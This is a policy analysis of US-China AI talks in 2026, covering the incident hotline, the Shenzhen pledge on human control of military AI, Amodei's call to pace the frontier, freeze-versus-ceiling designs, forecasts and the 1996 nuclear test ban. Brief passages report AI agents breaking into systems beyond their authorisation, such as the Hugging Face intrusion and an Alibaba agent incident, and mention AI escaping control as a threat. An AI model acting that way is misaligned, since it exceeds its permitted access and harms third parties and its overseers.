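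The dialogue began four months later as part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met vice-premier He Lifeng and China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. Bessent said Washington had proposed an emergency line for AI incidents and discussed a mechanism for dialogue. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda. Beijing at first confirmed only that the two sides had discussed AI, according to Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura*. On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

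He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, so a proposal made to him in that setting can reach Xi quickly. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions on tariffs and chips, and they may treat AI safety as another bargaining chip. The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, which regulate AI in China, know far more than they do about how models fail. Neither government has said how large a part its AI specialists will play.

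Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts on the outcome. Each describes a dialogue about "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026".

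The two sides also used different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both governments had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The American wording could confuse outsiders, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the American text uses it for AI in general. The channel is therefore not meant only for future systems.

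### What would count as an incident

Neither government has explained what would oblige it to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line.

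Specialists interviewed by the American state-funded broadcaster VOA suggested answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely case was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be escalated quickly to both leaders.

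A government that detects an intrusion may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call from Washington with technical evidence might persuade Beijing not to retaliate. But Beijing would have to believe the caller, and Washington might have to reveal details of the model that it wanted to keep secret. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

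He also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. China's cybersecurity rules provide part of one, but the Chinese officials who operate the channel might never learn of an accident inside a laboratory, like the ROME agent's at Alibaba.

A working channel could make restraint slightly more likely by giving Chinese leaders another way to learn about dangerous failures, but it wouldn't require either government to stop anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

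### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the next round before he left for China in November. He wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer to developers' work than anything else Washington is known to have proposed. Better tests might lead a company to delay a dangerous model, but exchanging methods would leave that decision with the company and its own government.

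On 16 November, three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls with rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

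The leaders met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Its one sentence on AI does not mention military decisions or chip controls.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He soon gave a narrower version, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Both remarks appear in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

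The difference matters because an army makes many decisions smaller than a major operation. The first version might require a human to approve every drone strike, but the second perhaps only the start of the campaign. Under either version, "involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button in two seconds.

Neither version appears in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account of the talks. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

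Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, but the Shenzhen promise about military decisions rests on an American official's television interview. Chinese commanders have no published text to follow, and Washington would have difficulty accusing Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen promise. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since such a promise would naturally extend the Lima one and fits Xi's repeated statements about human control.

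### Has the dialogue met again?

The exchange due in November doesn't seem to have taken place as a separate meeting. Officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange, since VOA had reported that the next round would likely take place around or during the summit there. If so, there is little sign that the exchange included technical work.

Other working groups did meet that month. Military officials held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed maritime safety in Shanghai during the week of the summit (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Agriculture officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). The Chinese authorities announced each of these meetings and gave its dates, so the lack of any mention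 of an AI session probably means that none took place.

Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working. In November The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other. That sounds more tentative than September's promise to establish one, though the difference may only reflect the newspaper's caution. Trump and Xi should have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

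### How China received Amodei's essay

The most prominent American appeal for a slowdown came from a company rather than the government. On 12 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked leading laboratories to slow work on their most powerful models. He also wanted the slowdown to become global, which he said would be much harder and require cooperation with China, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

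In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. He also wanted tougher action against the theft of model weights and distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. He wrote that these measures, if carried out well, could slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

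The two halves of the essay are consistent from an American point of view, because a longer lead would let American laboratories slow down without Chinese ones overtaking them. To China, however, Amodei was asking for cooperation while proposing to make China fall further behind.

Global Times, a state-run tabloid, published a commentary the next day accusing Amodei of proposing a quiet cold war over AI in the essay. Under his proposal, it said, the United States would extend its lead through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies and shut China out of global governance. The commentary was not a government statement, but that month the foreign ministry also dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

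Engineers at Chinese laboratories were equally hostile. Lin Junyang, a former lead researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that Americans were telling him to slow down just as Chinese developers were trying to speed up. Ronny He of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, asked why Americans always got to set the rules and then change them.

Zhang Xuanming of the Qwen team posted a more substantial objection on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so he was answering the wider campaign for a pause. He argued that companies that already have resources can withstand a pause, but that a general one could close the frontier before newcomers have had a chance to compete. This objection would apply even if American laboratories honoured the agreement. A mutual pause would stop China's lag from growing, but would also keep China in second place for as long as it lasted.

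These posts are weak evidence about what the leadership would accept. Engineers don't make national policy, and their careers depend on building better models. They also posted on X, which China blocks, so they were mainly addressing foreigners and others in the industry.

Their employers, though, kept investing in frontier AI. On the day after Amodei's essay, Z.ai announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and set aside 60% of it, about 20 billion yuan, for its next model and a system that could train itself. Two days before Trump received Xi in Washington, Alibaba said it was developing a model with up to 10 trillion parameters and planning 20 gigawatts of data centres.

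Selina Xu leads research on China and AI policy in the office of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In an online post that Prensa Libre quoted in September, she wrote that China believes American chip controls are already forcing it to slow down. She had heard Chinese policymakers say that the United States was already slowing them down.

Xu did not identify these policymakers or say how many she had heard, and they may have been repeating a line meant for foreigners. The Los Angeles Times notes that Beijing has often sought better terms by stressing that it is behind, as it did when joining the World Trade Organization. Even so, the remark is more informative than the attacks on Amodei. It suggests that some officials see the chip controls as a slowdown China has already suffered without getting anything in return. They would probably consider an equal pause unfair unless Washington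 also took those controls into account.

### Communication and use, but no limit on development

In these talks, Beijing has agreed to communicate through the dialogue and the incident channel. It has also made a narrow commitment about how AI is used, endorsing human control over nuclear weapons and possibly over other military decisions. Neither commitment is restraint in the sense used here, because neither would delay a training run or stop a developer from releasing a model.

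Both kinds of commitment suit China's leaders, who can talk about AI as equals of the Americans without opening a data centre to inspectors. The promises also match what Xi already says about human control. Chan told Prensa Libre that existential risk is not a major topic among Chinese policymakers, but that China and the United States increasingly share worries about cybersecurity, biological weapons and non-state groups.

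Every American proposal that has become public concerned communication, military use or the exchange of testing methods, so there is no public evidence that Beijing turned down something more ambitious. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. They saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to speed up to win.

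Trump himself has rejected slowing down. He dismissed the September appeals as a hoax and said whoever won with AI would win everything. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control, but Xi did not propose limiting development either. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

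The chip controls limit Chinese development, but Washington imposed them alone and left its own companies free to train models. Amodei's essay wasn't an American offer either, because he could not commit the government, which rejected his advice. No one with the authority to offer Xi a mutual limit is known to have done so. This case therefore fails on the first of the four questions, whether an offer reached someone who could accept it.

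The United States may have made a private offer, but that seems unlikely because the president objects so loudly to slowing down. After his public remarks, American negotiators would also have struggled to make such an offer credible.

Beijing hasn't proposed a mutual limit either, which is some evidence that it doesn't want one. Xi met Trump three times in 2026 and could have suggested a shared cap on training at any of those meetings. The closest Chinese idea, Liu Chong's plan for graded responses to AI dangers, came from a think-tank scholar, not the government. Elly Rostoum, a former American intelligence analyst, told Prensa Libre that neither side wants to give up AI development or slow it down.

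However, Xi's silence is harder to interpret than a refusal, because he had good reason to expect Trump to reject a proposal, and a failed proposal could have made China look anxious about losing the race.

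## What a credible reciprocal offer would have to contain

Nobody who can commit the United States has offered Xi a mutual limit, so there is no direct evidence of how he would respond to one. It is easier to work out what he would want the offer to contain, because Chinese officials and scholars have explained what they distrust in American proposals, and simple arithmetic shows what each side would give up.

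The main difficulty is that China is behind in frontier AI. If both countries stopped today, American laboratories would keep their lead and Chinese ones would lose their chance to catch up. Beijing would therefore want Washington to restrict its own laboratories first, or at least at the same time. It would also want terms that don't make second place permanent, and a reason to believe the next American president would keep the promise.

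### Restricting American laboratories first

In August 2026, a few weeks before the talks in New York, the commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian attacked Anthropic. It said Washington had to prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

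*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already met most of this condition. It points out that the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Chinese open models face none of the federal restrictions.

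A suspicious official in Beijing would probably find these measures unconvincing. The federal licensing system is secret, the Illinois audits are more than a year away, and none of them stops a company from training a stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training after the July incidents, but they made that decision themselves and had largely resumed by September.

A limit on training would be better evidence. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares several ways to slow US laboratories. The group prefers a cap on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging compliance. Whatever its merits at home, that rule would be a poor signal to China, because Chinese officials would have to trust American assessors about a number that nobody can measure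 directly. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute would be cruder but much easier for foreigners to understand.

The country that is ahead can also pause first without losing its lead. If American laboratories are eight months ahead, they could stop for three months and still lead by five. Such a pause would test the belief, held by people in both countries, that the other side won't slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A week later, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

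### Freeze or ceiling: a worked example

The two governments could agree to a freeze, which would keep each country's laboratories at their current level, or to a ceiling that neither country may pass. Under a ceiling, a country below the agreed level could continue development until it reached that level.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, puts the American lead at eight months. If both sides froze development today, that gap would last as long as the freeze. If they instead agreed to a ceiling at today's American frontier, American laboratories would have to stop at once, while Chinese laboratories could continue until they reached it, which would take about eight months at their current pace.

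McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimates that much tighter chip controls could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. A freeze agreed at that point would preserve the longer lead, and under a ceiling, China would need 18 to 24 months to reach the limit.

He also writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month gap is two doublings, so a freeze would leave the best American models roughly four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. The last column of the table applies the same rule to the other lags. The table's first row uses a much lower estimate from June 2026, which Shen reported in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*.

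| Lag when the deal starts | Gap under a freeze | Time for China to draw level under a ceiling | American advantage that a freeze preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 100 days | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 4 times |
| 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 23 times |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 64 times |

A single figure for the lag leaves out large differences between tasks, and the experts disagree about its size. In June 2026, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus expected the American lead on 1 January 2027 to be only about two months on each of three measures (*US restricts compute before 2026?*).

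The assumption of an unchanged pace is weakest in the last two rows, because the lag can grow only if China advances more slowly than the United States. Suppose the lag took two years to grow from eight months to 18. China would have made 14 months of progress in 24 months, and at that speed it would need about 31 months to reach the ceiling. If the lag grew to 24 months over the same two years, China would need six years. McGuire doesn't say how quickly the gap would widen, so the two years are only an illustration. Still, a ceiling offered after a long squeeze would probably be worth much less to Beijing than one offered now.

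The example also treats the ceiling as a limit on capability, which is hard to measure. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but both sides could keep improving their methods under it, and American laboratories have far more chips for experiments. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. China might therefore never catch up under a compute ceiling.

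The two sides would also have to agree on how capable the most advanced American models are. If the best ones are unreleased, their developers would have to reveal them, or Beijing would suspect that the US had more capable models than it had disclosed.

Other designs resemble one of these two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead an agreement limiting the scale of training for everyone. If the limit were below the scale both countries had already reached, it would work like a freeze, since each would keep its existing models and neither could build better ones by scaling up.

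*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict development only once serious threats appeared. American laboratories would presumably reach that point first and have to wait while Chinese ones caught up, so the treaty would act as a ceiling that takes effect later. Beijing would be relying on Washington to stop when continuing looked most rewarding.

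A compromise between the two is also possible. If American laboratories stopped first and Chinese ones continued for four more months before a general freeze, the gap would halve from eight months to four.

How bad a freeze looks to Beijing depends on what it expects to happen without one. If China's leaders think they will catch up with the United States within two years, a freeze would prevent that. If they think they will stay eight months behind whatever they do, they would lose little ground by stopping. If they expect the gap to widen, a freeze would help them. Most of the disagreement among American analysts is about how Washington could change this expectation, or whether it should try.

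### Why Washington might refuse a ceiling

Beijing would prefer the ceiling, but the United States would give up its whole lead under it. McGuire argues that a smaller gap makes it easier for China to threaten the United States with its own AI and sends more of the economic gains to Chinese companies. Bessent said in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warns that if Washington limits its own companies, other countries can use the time to catch up with or overtake them.

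The timing is also a problem, because China would benefit in the first eight months, while the United States would have to wait until Chinese laboratories reached the ceiling and stopped. If they didn't stop, the United States would have lost its lead and gained nothing in return.

The United States would still keep some of its advantage under the ceiling. American companies would no longer have better models, but with many more chips they could run many more copies and serve more customers. Although this may do little to reassure officials who fear a single brilliant Chinese cyberattack, it means the United States would give up less than the table implies.

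R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of talks that went too far. It is also a warning against freezes. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave. If an AI freeze preserved an American advantage of 18 months, Beijing might well sign it while weak and leave once it felt strong.

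If China is only two or three months behind, the choice between a freeze and a ceiling matters much less, because a ceiling would make the United States give up only a short lead. But Chinese leaders who thought they were that close might expect to pass the Americans soon and want no limit.

### A promise that survives the next president

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a weak basis for a long agreement, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* already doubted how much he could deliver after Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". That month Bessent had complained publicly that the Commerce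 Department was slow to restrict chip exports. The department's latest chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

A president's personal commitment is easy to reverse. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although China had helped to negotiate it. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and even then a president might withdraw from it, as George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An American law limiting training at home would be harder to reverse, because only Congress could repeal it. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. But she is only one member, and Trump could veto a bill.

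The deal can be designed so that Beijing has to rely less on promises. Under a ceiling, each month that American laboratories stand still cuts China's lag by a month, and no later president can reverse that gain. A freeze that collapsed would leave China with no such gain. Requiring both governments to renew the limit every three months would also help, because each could see that the other had kept it before agreeing to more.

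The promise should also concern something outsiders can observe. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hackers "with the intent of" helping their own companies. The deal soon failed. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and he regards the failure as a warning for AI.

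### What Chinese experts ask for

Chinese scholars published several lists of conditions around the May summit, collected in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the most specific list. She wanted reciprocity in areas such as reporting incidents and evaluating models, and said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She wanted cooperation to be limited to serious dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and not to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. She also wanted developing countries to have a say.

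Two scholars at Tsinghua University were similarly cautious. Xiao Qian thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as joint or parallel exercises to practice responding to an AI emergency. Sun Chenghao stressed red lines acceptable to both governments, much as Yuyuan Tantian did in August.

None of these people asked for a cap on training or said that China would accept one. Their conditions concern who writes the rules and how far the rules reach. A cap that the two governments negotiated could probably meet those conditions. A cap that American laboratories drafted, with chip controls attached, as Dario Amodei suggested in September, would fail the condition on who writes the rules.

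Chinese companies and officials have more practical requests. People the Asia Society interviewed at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July said that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They most often asked Washington to remove Chinese companies from those blacklists, a gesture they described as easy for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

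Such an offer might begin with Congress barring American companies for one year from training anything more capable than their best current model. Washington would invite China to continue until it reached the same level and then stop, with inspectors from each country checking the other. The Commerce Department would take a few Chinese AI companies off its blacklist but keep the chip controls. If China caught up after about eight months, both countries would stay at that level for the remaining four, and the limit would then lapse unless both renewed it. Beijing could still refuse, because even with equal models China would have far fewer chips to run them on.

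### McGuire's three routes

McGuire considers China "extremely unlikely" to accept any real constraint on its ability to close the gap. He expects this to hold as long as Chinese leaders believe they can catch up and don't fear punishment for cheating. He sees three ways this could change.

The first is concessions, in which Washington would loosen its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing kept its side of the bargain. McGuire rejects this as a gamble on China's goodwill. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also opposes trading "chips for safety", although he is much keener on talks than McGuire is. Another weakness is that Beijing could break its promise at any time, and Washington couldn't recall the chips it had already delivered.

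Offering China older chips may achieve little. Udinmwen reported that Bessent said in November there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own. The Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips, so offering newer ones might achieve more. Taking companies off a blacklist is a safer concession, because the Commerce Department could put them back.

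McGuire prefers "maximum pressure". He would close every loophole in the chip controls and widen the American lead until Beijing feared American AI enough to welcome limits on it, even if that meant accepting limits on Chinese AI. A country that expects to fall further behind has reason to want a freeze early. Bessent offered some support for this view in May when he said that the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

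The evidence from China points the other way. Washington has restricted advanced chips since 2022, and Beijing has responded by investing in its own while insisting on its right to develop. McGuire would answer that the controls leaked, so the policy has never been properly tested. But Chinese commentators also tend to see American pressure as a sign of nervousness. When Anthropic published a paper in May with a scenario in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months, the official science newspaper attacked it in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. People who believe that will expect to do better by waiting.

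Maximum pressure also undermines the offer that should follow it. If the United States were two years ahead, it would need a deal less, and China could do little to punish it for cheating. McGuire concedes that Beijing would have "little leverage" and treats this as a reason it would comply, but it is just as good a reason for Beijing to doubt that Washington would comply.

His third route is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He notes that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced nothing substantive before the crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. He doesn't recommend waiting, because the disaster would have to be terrible enough to change Chinese leaders' minds.

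The history is a little more encouraging than he suggests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or a crisis on that scale. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Reciprocal restraint was therefore possible without a catastrophe, but nothing kept a country from leaving once it wanted to.

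### The case for making an offer

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, are more hopeful. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they argue that advanced AI could destabilise China and the United States at once by putting people out of work, helping terrorists or escaping control. If that happened, and the United States slowed its own laboratories and offered mutual audits, they think China would have "a strong incentive to agree", because each government would want to be sure that the other wasn't being reckless.

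This proposal handles credibility better than any other, because the United States acts first and lets Chinese inspectors see the results. It also depends on instability serious enough to frighten both governments, so it is McGuire's third route with an offer prepared in advance. The two Mythos-era scares in American laboratories didn't come close to frightening Beijing that much, and instead strengthened the case there for catching up.

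Shared danger doesn't guarantee a shared interest in stopping, either. Choussat and Khoja point to the end of the Cold War, when Americans and Russians inspected each other's bases and counted warheads. Those two countries had roughly equal arsenals, so neither had to accept second place, whereas China would. Inspections might partly make up for this, since Chinese inspectors who could read an American laboratory's code and records would learn how it builds its models. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can already steal most of those secrets. If so, Washington would lose little by allowing the inspections. Otherwise, the inspections would help China catch up, making the offer more attractive to Beijing and harder to sell in Congress.

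Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued against waiting for a disaster. It said Washington should brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face break-in and ask outright whether they were open to slowing development in response to genuine security threats. Beijing's motive would be to protect the Party's rule, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing chaos across the country. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders are more afraid of an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model than of their own companies doing so, and would want to know what Washington was doing to prevent it.

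It suggested five results for September. The governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to meet again, which covers the first suggestion and part of the third. Nothing public suggests that they defined a genuine security threat, promised to share research on controlling AI, or said anything jointly about pacing. There is no sign that the Americans asked the central question, so the opening remains untested, and it may be closing. Guo told CNA in November that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

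Scott Singer also wanted talks in 2026, but with smaller aims. He proposed that the two sides compare how they test models for extreme risks, and thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. He saw an opening because Chinese institutions had begun to take the worst risks seriously. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had built its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

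Other American experts make similarly modest proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a regular exchange of methods, a kind of dialogue that "is not a negotiation at all". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes his plan, "AI safety in parallel", as modest and pragmatic.

Such talks are easy to start because neither side has to give anything up, but for the same reason they can't show whether Beijing would accept a limit. They could make a later offer more believable by giving officials on both sides a common way to describe a dangerous model and some experience of each other's honesty. The Center for American Progress has a better way to find out what Beijing would accept, which is to ask about a slowdown. The United States would give up little by asking, and even a refusal would be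 informative. But the question would not count as an offer if it came from an administration that rejects slowing down at home.

### Numerical forecasts

Few people have put numbers on any of this. The forecast closest to a mutual limit is a Metaculus question, "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", which stood at 9% on 4 June 2026, apparently with 144 forecasters. The whole period falls within Trump's term, so they were in effect estimating the chance that he would change course. That estimate came before the Hugging Face break-in and before he publicly dismissed the appeals for a slowdown.

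The same site has two broader questions. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, which opened in March 2024, forecasters estimate the chance that the two countries will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is worded almost identically but requires only a treaty "signed by the US and China". Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* has later figures for both.

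| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | 8 October 2024 (Metaculus) | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | 4 July 2025 (Metaculus) | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | 11 August 2025 (Metaculus) | 16% | 25% | – |
| Treaty signed | 26 December 2024 (Metaculus) | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Treaty signed | 11 August 2025 (Metaculus) | 26% | 40% | 50% |

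In late 2024, forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI treaty for 2035 were 30% on one question and about 60% on the other. Both figures overstate the chance of restraint, because a treaty that only monitored AI would count in either question. Signing a treaty is easier than ratifying it, which explains some of the difference but hardly a gap this large. Different people probably answered each question, and small changes in wording seem to move the results a lot.

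In March 2026, the Manifold market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a formal moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. Manifold users bet with play money, and this market had so few traders that one confident person could have moved the price.

Kimmel's survey comes nearest to an expert panel. He asked 13 specialists, including seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. These ratings are about how well talks might go, so they can't be turned into odds of an agreement. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term, and that Plan A, a proposal that envisages a training pause by 2029, is too optimistic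 about China.

No forecasting site or expert panel appears to have published odds that China would pause training on its own. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of restrictions on American computing capacity before 2050 at about 40%, which is relevant to whether Washington could ever show restraint first.

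## China's acceptance of the nuclear test ban in 1996

China has at least once accepted an international limit on a strategic technology while it was well behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, when the United States had carried out more than twenty times as many nuclear tests. China had rejected the narrower test ban of 1963.

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those for civil engineering. The five main nuclear powers take this to cover any test, however small, that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the ban. They may still simulate explosions on computers and run experiments that don't start such a reaction. The treaty doesn't limit how many warheads a country may own.

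### Why the ban cost China more

Weapons designers use test data to develop new warheads and to check their computer simulations. China had much less of this data than the United States, Russia or France.

| Country | Tests | Last test before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 1,000 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | About 700 | October 1990 |
| France | About 200 | January 1996 |
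| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |

Ten more tests would have increased China's total by more than a fifth and the American total by about 1%. The ban froze testing totals where they stood instead of setting a common ceiling, so China could not catch up by testing more. Britain had tested no more often than China, but it had access to American data and had used the American test site in Nevada.

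China reduced the disadvantage of accepting the ban by being the last to stop testing. When it conducted its final test, the United States had not tested for almost four years and Russia had not tested for almost six.

### Six tests during the talks

On 5 October 1993 China promised to help conclude a test ban treaty by 1996, and on the same day it exploded a nuclear bomb at Lop Nur, its test site in western Xinjiang. Negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996. One of the 1995 tests came three days after the end of a conference that had extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries give up nuclear weapons, and called for a test ban by 1996. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, recounts that France also tested after the conference.

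On 29 July 1996 China carried out its 45th nuclear test and announced a moratorium on testing that would begin the next day. The UN General Assembly approved the test ban treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, and China signed it on the day it opened for signature.

The treaty has still not entered into force. According to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 44 named countries must ratify it first. Nine of them, including China, the United States and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China's legislature has never approved the treaty. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that the ban still works in practice because the five powers have promised not to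 test.

### Inspections and American intelligence

According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account by Zou Yunhua that is sympathetic to the Chinese side, China held out on two issues late in the talks. It feared that other countries would abuse on-site inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only once every country able to test had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel.

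The dispute over inspections was partly about what evidence could justify one. The United States wanted to use information from its own satellites and sensors. China preferred to rely on the treaty's international monitoring network, since few countries could match American intelligence and the Americans could choose what to reveal. China also had reason to distrust the Americans because in 1993 they had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors found none on board.

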